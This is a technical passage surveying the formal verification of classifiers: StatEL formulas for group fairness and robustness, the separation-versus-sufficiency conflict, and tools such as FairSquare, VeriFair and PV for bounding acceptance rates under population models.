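An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier err. A verifier looks for one with the query

∃x: |x − x0| ≤ ε ∧ C(x) ≠ C(x0)

which is MACE's query with ε in place of δ. This suggests that adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations are the same object. The same solver finds both, and the distance to the nearest explanation is also the limit of robustness.

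Mohammadi and colleagues accept that the two problems are formally similar but hold that they differ in meaning and in practice. Karimi and colleagues locate the difference in the goals. A counterfactual explanation should be plausible and something a person can act on, whereas an adversarial example should be imperceptible to people and can be quite unlike real data. One can turn these goals into conditions on x:

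| | Adversarial example | Counterfactual explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | at most ε | as small as possible, however large that is |
| Correct class of x | the same as for x0 | no condition |
| Change from x0 to x | no condition | feasible |
| x itself | looks like x0 to a person | plausible |

These conditions distinguish counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. An accepted applicant with twice the income can be a good explanation without being an attack. Invisible noise added to an image produces an attack, but gives nobody useful advice. One input can still meet both sets of conditions. Karimi and colleagues point out that a very precise search may tell someone that a few more dollars in their account would have changed the decision. This change is feasible and plausible, but if it makes no difference to whether the person will repay, the input is also an adversarial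 example. Karimi and colleagues attribute such cases to the classifier rather than the search, and suggest that developers use them to find weaknesses before deployment.

A solver can check every condition except the one on the correct class, which concerns the world and not the classifier. Suppose a rejected loan applicant follows the bank's advice to improve their repayment record by paying off one debt with another. The new record is a true counterfactual explanation of the rejection. If the risk of default is unchanged, it is also an adversarial example that the bank has accepted.

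## Group fairness as a formula about a dataset

LOAN RULE accepts exactly when employed ∧ (male ∨ owner). Of the eight possible male applicants, it accepts the four who have jobs. Of the eight possible female applicants, it accepts the two who have jobs and own property. So it accepts men at twice the rate of women if all sixteen kinds of applicant are equally common. But the rates are equal if every applicant is an employed owner, so whether the rule accepts men and women at the same rate depends on who applies as well as on the sixteen decisions.

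The attribute-change formula has no such gap. Once the dataset contains Alice's rejection and the acceptance of a man who otherwise matches her, the formula is false no matter who else is added. The same pair does not refute equality of rates. If an employed woman who owns property is added and accepted, and an unemployed man is added and rejected, both rates are 50%. Adding people can always balance the rates, as long as further applicants from each group could receive either decision. Equality of rates is therefore not a k-safety property for any k, for the same reason that a limit on mean response time is not.

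Once each kind of applicant has a fixed weight, a few decisions can be enough to refute equal acceptance rates for men and women. Suppose the sixteen kinds of applicant, eight male and eight female, have equal weight. If the classifier accepts four kinds of men and rejects five kinds of women, the male rate is at least 4/8 and the female rate is at most 3/8, so these nine decisions show that the rates differ.

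Definitions of group fairness therefore name a distribution. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) calls a classifier fair only with respect to a distribution P. *Algorithmic Fairness* defines demographic parity under a distribution D as

|P_D(accept | group 0) − P_D(accept | group 1)| ≤ ε

A dataset is the simplest such distribution, with equal weight on every row. *Algorithmic Fairness* also lists the "80% rule", under which the lower acceptance rate must be at least 0.8 times the higher one. This rule can disagree with a limit on the difference between the two rates. If a bank accepts 6% of men and 4% of women, the difference is only 0.02, but the ratio is 0.67, which breaks the 80% rule.

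### A logic whose worlds are datasets

In BCL, a world is one input, so no formula can state a rate. In StatEL, as first presented in *Statistical Epistemic Logic* (Kawamoto, 2019), a world is a probability distribution. For example, a coin may be fair in one world and land heads 40% of the time in another. One flip barely helps to tell which world is the actual one, but 500 flips separate them quite well. An observer cannot distinguish the actual world from those within some statistical distance ε of it, and knows a statement if it is true in all of them. Kawamoto used this logic to describe hypothesis tests and differential privacy, a guarantee for people whose records are in a database.

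In the version for classifiers, where Kawamoto uses datasets as worlds, every row contains an input x, its actual class y and the class ŷ that the classifier predicts. The language has two levels. Static formulas describe one row and use only ¬ and ∧, as in "woman ∧ ¬accept". Dataset formulas describe the whole dataset and can use these operators:

- P_I ψ is true if the share of rows that satisfy ψ lies in the set I.
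- ψ ⊃ φ is true if φ is true of the smaller dataset that contains only the rows satisfying ψ.
- ψ ∼(v, ε) ψ′ is true if the values of column v have nearly the same distribution in the rows satisfying ψ as in those satisfying ψ′, with a distance of at most ε.
- Δ_T φ is true if φ is true after a transformation T of the dataset, such as removing faulty records.
- K φ is true if φ is true of every dataset that counts as close to the present one.

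The position of ¬ changes a formula's meaning. If P_1 means "with a share of exactly 1", then ¬P_1 accept is true when the bank rejects at least one applicant, but P_1 ¬accept is true only when it rejects all of them.

The symbol ⊃ looks like an ordinary "if … then" but expresses a conditional probability. In Kawamoto's example, a self-driving car has to detect pedestrians who are crossing the road. Recall is the share of actual positives that the classifier detects, so

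snowy ⊃ (pedestrian ⊃ P_0.8 detected)

means that the car detects 80% of the pedestrians in photographs taken on snowy days. An ordinary implication is true when its first part never applies. By contrast, ψ ⊃ φ is false when no row satisfies ψ, because there is then no smaller dataset on which to evaluate φ. Kawamoto suggests writing ψ ⊃ ⊥, where ⊥ is always false, to express that no row satisfies ψ. By the paper's own definition that formula can never be true. A formula that works is ¬(ψ ⊃ ⊤), where ⊤ is always true.

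The operator ∼ has the same feature, so a fairness formula about women and men is false at a dataset without women. This convention makes sense for an audit, since a bank should not pass merely because no women applied.

Kawamoto compares predictions using total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. If the only outcomes are "accept" and "reject", this is the difference between the acceptance rates. With four or more classes, it can be larger than the difference for any single class. Suppose a bank gives the credit grades A, B, C and D to 40%, 10%, 40% and 10% of men, and to 30%, 20%, 30% and 20% of women. The rates for each grade differ by 10 percentage points, but the total variation is 20 percentage points, because 80% of men and 60% of women receive an A or a C.

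### Four formulas and one dataset

Following an existing classification, Kawamoto sorts group fairness criteria into independence, separation and sufficiency. Equal opportunity is a weaker form of separation. In the loan example, with "repays" for applicants who repay or would repay a loan and "defaults" for the others, the formulas are:

| Criterion | Formula |
|---|---|
| Independence (demographic parity) | woman ∼(ŷ, ε) man |
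| Separation (equalized odds) | (woman ∧ repays) ∼(ŷ, ε) (man ∧ repays), and the same with "defaults" |
| Equal opportunity | (woman ∧ repays) ∼(ŷ, 0) (man ∧ repays) |
| Sufficiency | (woman ∧ accept) ∼(y, ε) (man ∧ accept), and the same with "reject" |

Kawamoto's versions also include the clause that ŷ is the classifier's output for x. The table omits this clause because it is true in every row of the dataset if the predictions come from the classifier. With more than two classes, separation has one condition for each actual class and sufficiency has one for each predicted class.

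Independence means that women and men receive loans at the same rate. Separation means that this holds both among people who would repay and among people who would default. Equal opportunity requires it only among people who would repay, because a loan is an advantage that they should have an equal chance of getting. Sufficiency reverses the roles of y and ŷ, so women and men who are accepted must repay at the same rate, and women and men who are rejected must be equally likely to have repaid if they had received loans.

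Suppose ten women and ten men apply to a bank, with these results:

| | Accepted, repays | Accepted, defaults | Rejected, would repay | Rejected, would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Men | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The bank accepts 4 of 10 women and 6 of 10 men. The distributions over acceptance and rejection are (0.4, 0.6) for women and (0.6, 0.4) for men, and the total variation distance between them is 0.2. Independence therefore holds for ε = 0.2 but fails for ε = 0.1.

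Equal opportunity holds exactly, since the bank accepts four of the five women who repay and four of the five men who repay. Separation needs a tolerance of 0.4, because the bank accepts none of the five women who default but two of the five men who default. Sufficiency needs a tolerance of 1/3, because all four accepted women repay but only four of the six accepted men do. The gap is smaller among rejected applicants, where 1/6 of the women and 1/4 of the men would have repaid.

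*Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022) distinguishes two further criteria. Predictive parity is the half of sufficiency that concerns accepted people. Conditional statistical parity requires equal acceptance rates among people who share some legitimate attribute. In StatEL, this can be written as

employed ⊃ (woman ∼(ŷ, ε) man)

On a dataset with one applicant of each of the sixteen kinds, LOAN RULE's overall acceptance rates for men and women differ by 0.25. Among the employed, the rule accepts all the men and half of the women, so the difference is 0.5. The overall difference is smaller because it includes unemployed applicants, whom the rule always rejects.

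None of these criteria can replace the attribute-change formula. If half of the men are employed without property, half of the women are employed owners and everyone else is unemployed, LOAN RULE accepts 50% of each group and satisfies independence, even though the outcome for every employed man depends on his gender. Conversely, the rule "accept when employed and owner" does not use gender, but it violates independence whenever a larger share of men than of women are employed owners.

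The formulas also differ in the data they require. Independence uses only the bank's decisions. Separation and the second half of sufficiency require knowing whether rejected applicants would have repaid, and a bank that lent them nothing never finds out. Kawamoto's model assumes an oracle that supplies the actual class of every input. That is reasonable for photographs of pedestrians, which a person can label by looking, but not for rejected applications, because no one can tell from them whether the applicant would have repaid.

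### Why separation and sufficiency conflict

The base rate of a group is the share of its members who are actually positive, which here means that they repay. If two groups have different base rates, separation and sufficiency can hardly ever hold together exactly. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) derives the conflict from one equation:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) · (1 − precision)/precision · (1 − miss rate)

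Here p is the base rate, and precision is the share of accepted people who repay. The miss rate is the share of repayers whom the bank rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of defaulters whom it accepts.

The equation comes from counting. In a group of N people, pN repay, and the bank accepts pN · (1 − miss rate) of them. Multiplying this by (1 − precision)/precision gives the number of accepted people who default. Dividing by (1 − p)N, the total number who default, gives the false positive rate.

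Suppose two groups of 100 people have base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, and the bank achieves a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in both. All the other numbers are then determined:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repay, accepted | 40 | 16 |
| Repay, rejected | 10 | 4 |
| Default, accepted | 10 | 4 |
| Default, rejected | 40 | 76 |
| False positive rate | 10/50 = 0.2 | 4/80 = 0.05 |
| Share of the rejected who would repay | 10/50 = 0.2 | 4/80 = 0.05 |

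People who default are four times as likely to get a loan if they belong to group A, so separation fails. Sufficiency also fails, because the groups have equal precision but differ in the last row.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* applies the equation to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so p/(1 − p) is 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. If the tool had equal precision and equal miss rates for both groups, its false positive rate would therefore have to be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

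There are exceptions. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that a classifier that predicts perfectly has a false positive rate of zero in every group, whatever the base rates. Its miss rate is also zero, and everyone it accepts is positive, so it satisfies both separation and sufficiency. A classifier that is always wrong also satisfies both. If both groups contain people who repay and people who default, these are the only exceptions.

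Independence is hard to combine with separation or sufficiency when base rates differ. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) restates the result that demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration, which is closely related to sufficiency, cannot all hold in that case. Independence and sufficiency already conflict without the third criterion. If the bank accepts the same share of each group, and the repayment rate is the same in both groups among accepted people and also among rejected people, then the groups' overall repayment rates must be equal. Independence and separation can hold together despite different base rates, but only if the bank accepts people who repay and people who default equally often, so that its decisions do not help predict repayment.

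The conflict concerns exact equality. In the table above, the largest difference relevant to separation is 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15, and the largest relevant to sufficiency is also 0.15. Both formulas therefore hold for ε = 0.15. StatEL does not fix ε, so someone still has to decide whether a difference of 0.15 is acceptable.

A bank can also remove the conflict by changing the dataset. Suppose it advertises to people in group A with very poor credit records, and 150 of them apply. It rejects them all, and all would have defaulted. Group A then has 250 applicants and a base rate of 0.2. Its false positive rate and the share of its rejected applicants who would repay both fall to 10/200, or 0.05. Its acceptance rate falls to 50/250, or 0.2, the same as in group B. Independence, separation and sufficiency now all hold exactly, although none of the original applicants gets a different decision. *The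 Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* describes the same weakness for defendants. If the number who do not reoffend rises but the number detained among them stays the same, the false positive rate falls. A fairness result therefore needs a description of how the bank or court collected its dataset, as well as the formula and the value of ε.

### Robustness of a whole dataset

With the operator K, one can require that a rate stay high when an adversary alters the inputs. Kawamoto measures how much the adversary has altered them by the ∞-Wasserstein distance. For two datasets of equal size, one pairs each input in the first with an input in the second so that the largest distance within any pair is as small as possible. That largest distance is the distance between the datasets. A dataset lies within ε of the original if an adversary can produce it by moving each input by at most ε. Total variation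 would be a poor measure of the alteration. If every image in a dataset changes by an invisible amount, the old and new datasets have no image in common, so their total variation is 1, the maximum.

The robustness formula applies K to recall:

K (positive ⊃ P_I detected)

With I = [0.9, 1], the formula requires the classifier to detect at least 90% of the positive inputs in every dataset within ε. The original dataset is at distance zero from itself, so the formula implies that ordinary recall is at least 90%. In pedestrian detection, this limits how often the classifier misses people crossing the road. Kawamoto proposes applying K to the other performance measures in the same way. For precision, this would limit how often an adversary can make the car brake when no one is there.

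The formula does not count how many of the original positive inputs an adversary can spoil. Suppose a classifier detects all ten images in a dataset of positive images. Within distance ε, an adversary can make the classifier miss one image that a person would still recognise as positive. The adversary can also change five others so much that a person would no longer call them positive. The classifier detects the remaining four whatever the adversary does.

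If the adversary alters only the first image, recall is 9/10. If the adversary also alters the other five, only five positive images remain and the classifier detects four of them, so recall is 4/5 and the formula with I = [0.9, 1] is false. The classifier misses one positive image in both cases, but the second case has half as many positive images.

This happens because the condition "positive" comes after K and so applies to the altered images. Kawamoto first considers the other order for a targeted attack, in which an adversary tries to make a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon:

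panda ⊃ K P_0 gibbon

This selects the original pandas and requires that none of them is ever classified as a "gibbon". Kawamoto rejects it because it tolerates no errors and because a person may no longer recognise the altered image as a panda. The same order would not help in the example with ten images. If the classifier agrees with people that the five images are no longer positive, its correct answers count as misses under "positive ⊃ K P_I detected", and the worst rate is 4/10.

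With K in front, a large ε can make the robustness formula false for every classifier. If an adversary can alter all ten images until a person no longer calls any of them positive, one of the datasets within ε contains no positive images. The part of the formula after K is false there, so the whole formula is false. StatEL can express a requirement that avoids both problems:

K P_[0, 0.1] (positive ∧ ¬detected)

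This limits the missed positives to 10% of all rows, including rows that are no longer positive. It is true in the example because the adversary can cause only one miss in ten rows.

### One input or the whole dataset?

Kawamoto's verbal definition of robustness differs from the formula. It takes any input from the dataset and any altered version ṽ within distance ε, and requires

Pr[C(ṽ) = ℓ | the actual class of ṽ is ℓ] > 1 − δ

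Read literally, the definition applies to one altered input at a time. The classifiers in the paper are deterministic, so C either assigns ṽ the class ℓ or does not, and the probability is 1 or 0. For every δ below 1, the definition therefore allows no errors. It amounts to local robustness around each input, restricted to altered inputs that still belong to class ℓ.

The formula allows some errors. With I = [0.8, 1], it is true of the ten images because the worst recall is 4/5. The verbal definition with δ = 0.2 is false because one altered image receives the wrong class. Kawamoto states that the definition and the formula express the same property, but the proof moves from a single altered input to the altered dataset without justification. The definition and the formula can agree only if the probability in the definition ranges over all the rows of an altered dataset. Kawamoto probably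 intended this, since δ would otherwise have no purpose.

The dataset reading gives a weaker guarantee to individuals. A car that satisfies the formula with I = [0.9, 1] may fail to detect a particular pedestrian under every alteration, as long as it detects enough of the others.

### "Counterfactual knowledge" in the first version

Kawamoto (2019), in *Towards Logical Specification of Statistical Machine Learning*, expressed fairness using a second knowledge operator instead of ∼. This operator, written here as K̄, covers the worlds that K leaves out. K̄ φ is true if φ is true at every dataset whose output distribution differs from the present one by more than ε. Kawamoto called this counterfactual knowledge because it describes what one would know if one had observed something different.

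The formula for independence starts from the data about men and states that no dataset whose output distribution is distinguishable from the men's is the data about women. The output distributions for women and men must then be within ε of each other. But the logic ranges over all possible datasets, including imaginary ones about women the bank has never seen, so the formula needs an additional part that restricts it to data from the actual dataset.

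The 2020 version replaced this construction with ∼, which compares the two subgroups directly. Kawamoto says the old operators made the presentation "more complicated and unintuitive" and mentions correcting errors in the earlier formulas. The 2020 version also omitted the 2019 paper's formula for individual fairness as defined by Dwork and colleagues, which set a bound on the outputs that depends on the distance between inputs.

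Counterfactual knowledge, K̄, ranges over all datasets beyond a certain distance, however far away, and changes nothing about any applicant. Despite the name, it has little to do with counterfactual explanations. An explanation of Alice's rejection describes a changed version of Alice, and Lewis's conditional concerns the closest worlds where its antecedent is true. K̄ is also unrelated to the counterfactual fairness of Kusner and colleagues, which requires a causal model.

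### What one can check

A program can evaluate the fairness formulas on a finite dataset in time proportional to the number of rows. It goes through the rows once and counts how many fall into each combination of group, actual class and predicted class, as in the tables above. It then computes every rate from these counts.

Kawamoto considers robustness formulas impossible to test in practice unless the model contains only a few datasets. K covers every dataset an adversary could produce, and nobody can list them all. A program also cannot determine when an altered image of a panda stops showing a panda, because "panda" has no mathematical definition.

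The problem is much easier if ε is so small that no alteration changes an image's actual class. The adversary can then alter each image independently, and the worst recall is the share of positive images around which the classifier is robust and correct. Computing it takes one local-robustness query per positive image, so the tools that certify accuracy on image datasets can already decide this case. They cannot decide the example in which five images lose their actual class, because a verifier would need a formula for human judgement.

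The 2020 paper offers no tool, and Kawamoto leaves checking algorithms to future work. *StatWhy*, by Kawamoto, Kobayashi and Suenaga, presents a later tool that checks programs that carry out hypothesis tests, but does not evaluate StatEL's fairness or robustness formulas. They note that StatEL cannot reason about the procedures of statistical methods, and they build instead on belief Hoare logic, which describes what a program's user may believe before and after each test. In one example, StatWhy detects the error in a program that runs two tests and reports only the smaller p-value when it should report the sum. An auditor who tests two branches of a bank for unequal acceptance rates and reports only the more striking result makes the same mistake, so a tool of this kind could support a fairness audit.

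*Toward A Logical Theory Of Fairness and Bias* (Belle, 2023) compares StatEL with a logic for agents that act and learn over time. Belle's logic can express that a bank's software never learns an applicant's gender while processing a loan. But it has no probabilities, so demographic parity becomes the statement that the agent knows that all men and all women receive the loan. Since Belle's example assumes that everyone is either a man or a woman, this means that everyone receives it. A bank that lends to half of each group therefore violates Belle's formula, although it satisfies Kawamoto's.

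Belle's treatment of equal opportunity contains two slips. The probabilistic formula quoted for equal opportunity is actually predictive parity, since it compares actual classes among people with a positive prediction. In the bank's dataset of twenty applicants, equal opportunity holds exactly but predictive parity fails by 1/3. The logical formula should require a good outcome for eligible men and for eligible women, but as printed, its second half requires one for everybody who is not an eligible man, including ineligible people. Belle's own example violates the printed formula because an ineligible woman does not get a high salary. Belle suggests combining the two approaches into one logic with both statistical measures and actions, which could cover a lender's repeated decisions as well as a single dataset.

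## Verifying group fairness under an input distribution

A program can check group fairness on a dataset by counting rows, but the result covers only those rows. A bank that wants to know how its classifier will treat future applicants needs a population model, a probability distribution over inputs that describes who is likely to apply. Demographic parity up to ε requires that the two groups' acceptance rates under this model differ by at most ε.

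Verifiers for robustness and individual fairness search for one input, or one pair of inputs, that violates the formula. Group fairness has no such counterexample. When features are continuous, any finite list of applicants has probability zero, so the decisions on those applicants cannot refute parity. A verifier must instead prove a lower or upper bound on the total probability of the accepted inputs.

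Random sampling is a viable method for estimating acceptance rates, because missing a few rare inputs hardly changes a rate. It cannot prove the attribute-change formula, since a single unsampled pair may violate it.

### Bounding a rate with boxes

Suppose that two groups apply to SMALL NETWORK, which accepts exactly when x1 + x2 ≥ 1.2 and x2 ≥ 0.6. In group 1, both features are uniform on [0, 1]. In group 2, x1 is uniform on [0, 1] but x2 is uniform on [0.5, 1]. To check parity up to 0.1, cut the unit square into regions:

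- Where x1 and x2 are both at least 0.6, the network accepts everyone. This box has area 0.16.
- Where x1 < 0.2 or x2 < 0.6, it rejects everyone. This region has area 0.68.
- Where x1 lies between 0.2 and 0.6 and x2 is at least 0.6, it accepts some applicants and rejects others. This box also has area 0.16.

The acceptance rate in group 1 is therefore between 0.16 and 0.32. Group 2 has the same number of people in half the space, so each box with x2 ≥ 0.5 has twice the probability, and the rate is between 0.32 and 0.64. These bounds allow any difference from 0 to 0.48, so they do not yet establish whether the classifier is fair.

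The next step is to split the undecided box into four squares. The network accepts everyone in the upper right square and rejects everyone in the lower left one, apart from a single corner point with probability zero. The other two squares remain undecided and can be split in the same way.

| Undecided boxes | Rate in group 1 | Rate in group 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 to 0.32 | 0.32 to 0.64 | 0 to 0.48 |
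| 2 | 0.20 to 0.28 | 0.40 to 0.56 | 0.12 to 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.22 to 0.26 | 0.44 to 0.52 | 0.18 to 0.30 |
| Exact value | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

The second row already refutes parity up to 0.1. It also refutes the 80% rule, since the ratio of the rates is at most 0.28/0.40 = 0.7.

Each round halves the undecided probability but doubles the number of undecided boxes. The number of boxes grows much faster with more features. With eight features, halving every side of the boxes along a decision boundary multiplies their number by about 2^7 = 128.

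The calculation also uses a rule that is not available to a verifier. A verifier has to bound the score, and for the box where both features are at least 0.6, interval bounds show only that z lies between −0.2 and 1. The verifier would have to split that box too, although the network accepts everyone in it.

### Earlier methods

**Volume computation.** Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017) presented FairSquare in *Quantifying Program Bias* and described it as the first verification tool for quantifying program bias. The user writes the population model and the classifier as two short programs. FairSquare translates both into one formula, whose solutions are the random draws that produce a given outcome, such as a woman receiving a job offer. The probability of that outcome is the volume of the region these solutions form, weighted by the probability density.

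To compute the region's probability, FairSquare uses an SMT solver to find a box that lies entirely inside the region. It adds the box's probability to a lower bound, then looks for another box that doesn't overlap the earlier ones. Doing the same outside the region gives an upper bound. Albarghouthi and colleagues prove that the bounds are always correct and converge to the exact value, so FairSquare eventually decides every problem in which the ratio of the rates is not exactly at the threshold. *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016), an earlier account of the tool, suggests using the boxes as a certificate, which an outsider could check by confirming that they lie in the right region and adding up their probabilities.

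Albarghouthi and colleagues tested 13 small classifiers that predict high or low income, each under three population models. FairSquare proved 21 of the 39 combinations fair and 11 unfair, and ran out of time on the other seven. None of the decision trees uses a person's sex, yet several were unfair. They modified one of these trees to give women a 15% chance of having a low-salary decision reversed. This made the tree provably fair under all three models and reduced its accuracy from 79% to 76%. The method did not scale. It timed out under every population model on a neural network with three inputs and two hidden neurons.

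**Sampling.** Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, took the opposite approach with VeriFair, which never looks inside the classifier. It draws random applicants from the population model, runs the classifier on them and estimates the acceptance rates. After n applicants from a group, the estimate is off by at most

r = √( (0.6·ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + (5/9)·ln(24/δ)) / n )

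with probability at least 1 − δ. Simpler bounds require the user to fix n beforehand. VeriFair looks at the estimates repeatedly and stops once they are clear enough, which gives chance more opportunities to mislead it. The slowly growing term with the double logarithm compensates for this.

For the two groups above, the estimated difference will be about 0.24. To refute parity up to 0.1, r must fall below 0.07 in each group. By this formula, that takes about 3,600 applicants per group if the probability of a wrong verdict may be at most 10⁻¹⁰, and about 2,300 if it may be 10⁻⁵. The number of applicants needed grows much more when the parity threshold is close to the actual difference. Refuting parity up to 0.23 would take about 720,000 applicants per group, and at exactly 0.24 VeriFair might never stop.

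VeriFair decided each of FairSquare's 39 problems within 200 seconds. Bastani and colleagues then applied it to a network that recognises sketches of dogs. The population model was a second network that generates sketches, and the two networks together have about 16 million parameters. The specification, a form of equal opportunity, required the recognition rate for sketches from outside the United States to be at least 85% of the rate for American ones. With an error probability of 10⁻¹⁰, VeriFair needed 28,000 samples and about ten minutes. The actual ratio was about 59%. With the required ratio set to 60%, the run took 84 hours, and at 59%, VeriFair had not reached a decision after 96 hours. Because a network generated the sketches, the results apply to human drawings only if the generated sketches resemble them.

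**Stochastic satisfiability.** In stochastic satisfiability, some variables of a formula are random, and the question is how probable it is that the formula comes out true. With R^p for "true with probability p", a query about LOAN RULE is

∃ male R^0.5 employed R^0.4 owner: employed ∧ (male ∨ owner)

When ∃ quantifies gender, the query returns the higher acceptance rate, 0.5, for men. With ∀ instead, it returns the lower rate, 0.5 · 0.4 = 0.2, for women. Parity therefore fails by 0.3. With several protected attributes, the same two queries find the most and least favoured combinations.

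*Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* (2022) cites Justicia, a tool from 2021 that verifies fairness in this way. A solver that computes the rates exactly from such formulas gives a verdict that is certain for the stated probabilities. But the query above assumes that women and men own property equally often. If they do not, the simplest remedy is to run a separate query for each group, using that group's probabilities.

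### Branch and bound on probabilities

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, returned to boxes but replaced the SMT solver with the fast bounding methods of robustness verifiers. Their algorithm, PV, keeps a list of undecided boxes for each probability in the specification and repeats four steps:

1. Select the boxes with the highest probability.
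2. Compute linear bounds on the network's output for all of them at once.
3. Remove the boxes that these bounds decide, and use their probabilities to tighten the bounds on the rate.
4. Split the remaining boxes along one feature.

After each round, PV checks whether the current bounds are enough to prove or refute the specification. If a feature has no upper limit, like income in some models, PV splits off finite pieces, each twice as long as the last, until the remaining part has negligible probability.

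PV splits only on inputs, whereas the best robustness verifiers split on ReLUs. A ReLU split in SMALL NETWORK cuts the square along the diagonal x1 = x2, and the probability of a slanted region is slow to compute. Input splits produce boxes, whose probabilities are easy to compute under many distributions, including Bayesian networks, which describe how features depend on each other. Boetius and colleagues also cover correlated normal distributions by adding a network layer that mixes independent normal variables.

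PV's bounds hold with certainty, not just with high probability. Boetius and colleagues also prove that PV is complete, provided that the specification does not hold with exact equality, that borderline outputs have probability zero and that the splitting rule eventually reaches every feature. The rule used in their experiments always chooses the split that seems most useful, so it does not meet the last condition. A variant that regularly splits the longest side meets the condition and performs about as well. PV does not account for rounding errors, so its proofs, like most proofs of robustness, apply to an idealised network.

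On the neural networks from FairSquare's tests, PV solved four more instances than FairSquare within 15 minutes. On the instances both solved, PV took a median of 4 seconds and FairSquare took 44.

Boetius and colleagues used the same algorithm to measure how often the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks violate a safety requirement when inputs are uniformly distributed. The exact rates come from ProVe_SLR, a slower tool that its developers ran on faster hardware.

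| Network | Exact rate | Time for exact rate | PV after 10 seconds | PV after 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N4,3 | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min | 0.17–2.92% | 1.12–1.75% |
| N4,9 | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min | 0.00–3.31% | 0.08–0.29% |
| N5,8 | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min | 0.90–4.13% | 1.97–2.57% |

Computing a guaranteed limit is sometimes faster than estimating one by sampling. For N4,3, a sampling tool needed 65 seconds to find an upper limit of 3.61% with 99.9% confidence, while PV had a guaranteed upper limit of 2.92% after 10 seconds. PV was faster and gave a tighter limit in 13 of 36 such comparisons.

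To find PV's limits, Boetius and colleagues built MiniACSIncome, a set of fairness problems based on US census data. A neural network with ten hidden neurons predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the specification is demographic parity between the sexes. The smallest problem uses sex as its only feature, and each of the next seven adds another, such as age, education or weekly working hours. A Bayesian network fitted to the data models the population.

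All the features are discrete, so one can also run the network on every possible person. This was faster than PV with up to three features, but PV was faster with four, where there are 38,000 possible people. PV solved each problem with up to seven features in under 30 minutes on an ordinary desktop computer without a graphics processor. It did not finish the problem with eight features, where there are 2.4 billion possible people, within an hour.

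With four features, even a layer of 10,000 neurons had little effect on PV's running time. Boetius and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this, because larger networks were no more accurate on this task and may have learned equally simple decision boundaries. The number of features limits PV more than the size of the network does. PV suits tabular data with a handful of features, whereas robustness verifiers handle images with thousands of pixels because they search only a tiny box around one image.

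### Equal rates and equal treatment

Boetius and colleagues consider the attribute-change formula insufficient, because a classifier that never receives the protected attribute satisfies it trivially. Parity cannot replace the formula, however, because neither requirement implies the other under a population model, as is also true for datasets.

Suppose that all the women and half of the men own property, and that half of each group has a job, independently of property ownership. LOAN RULE then accepts exactly half of each group, so PV could prove parity for any positive ε. But a quarter of the men have a job and no property, and the rule would reject each of them if he were a woman.

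Conversely, the rule "accept when employed and owner" ignores gender. If 80% of men and 40% of women own property, and half of each group still has a job, independently of ownership, the rule accepts 40% of the men and 20% of the women.

Individual fairness does guarantee parity when the other features have the same distribution in both groups, because a classifier that ignores gender must then accept both at the same rate. One of FairSquare's three population models treated all features as independent, and every verdict FairSquare reached under that model was "fair". Whether a gender-blind classifier has equal rates therefore depends on how gender relates to the other features, which the population model has to specify.

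### A proof about the wrong applicants

This dependence is the main objection to the approach, and FairSquare's results illustrate it. When Albarghouthi and colleagues replaced independent features with a Bayesian network learned from the same data, six of the classifiers went from provably fair to provably unfair. Both sets of proofs are correct, but they describe different populations, only one of which can resemble future applicants.

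VeriFair's error probability of 10⁻¹⁰ covers only sampling error, not errors in the model being sampled. Bastani and colleagues suggest fitting the model to data. If a bank uses 1,000 past applicants to estimate that half of all applicants have jobs, the estimate can easily be off by 0.03, and the applicant population may also change. *Algorithmic Fairness* points out that a system's own decisions can influence future inputs. Once people learn that SMALL NETWORK requires a repayment history of 0.6, those just below that threshold will try to reach it.

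One reply is to prove the result for a range of distributions. Suppose that the future applicants in each group differ from the population model by at most η in total variation, the distance that Kawamoto uses to compare predictions. Each acceptance rate then changes by at most η, and the difference between the rates by at most 2η. After the first split above, the difference for SMALL NETWORK was at least 0.12, so the refutation of parity up to 0.1 holds for any shift with η below 0.01. The exact difference is 0.24, so the refutation holds for any shift with η below 0.07. The extra computation needed to find the exact difference thus gives some protection against a wrong model. Likewise, a proof of parity up to 0.06 is also a proof of parity up to 0.1 for every shift of at most 0.02.

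Total variation allows for the worst possible shift, but a bank may know more about which shifts are plausible. Suppose it is unsure only about where group 2's range of repayment histories begins. If x2 is uniform on [a, 1], with a no greater than 0.6, the group's acceptance rate is 0.24/(1 − a). Parity up to 0.1 then fails for every a from 0.3 to 0.6, so the verdict does not require a to be exactly 0.5, the assumed value. Parity would hold if a were below about 0.29.

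The limit on η or the range for a still has to be justified outside the proof. This reply works best when the bank has several years of data and can measure how much its applicants have changed from year to year.

### Monitoring the actual applicants

The other reply is to use actual applicants. Bastani and colleagues note that VeriFair can run on them as they arrive, without a population model. An unfair classifier may then make decisions for a while before VeriFair detects the problem. The error bound also assumes that applicants are independent draws from one fixed distribution, so a gradual change in who applies would undermine it.

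*Algorithmic Fairness* models decisions as tosses of coins whose biases may differ from toss to toss, and examines what a monitor can guarantee as the biases change. The monitor reads the outcomes and returns an interval for the quantity of interest. It is pointwise sound if each interval is correct with probability at least 1 − δ, and uniformly sound if all its intervals are simultaneously correct with at least that probability. If a bank reads a report every day from a monitor that is only pointwise sound, with δ = 0.05, the report may be wrong on about 18 days a year.

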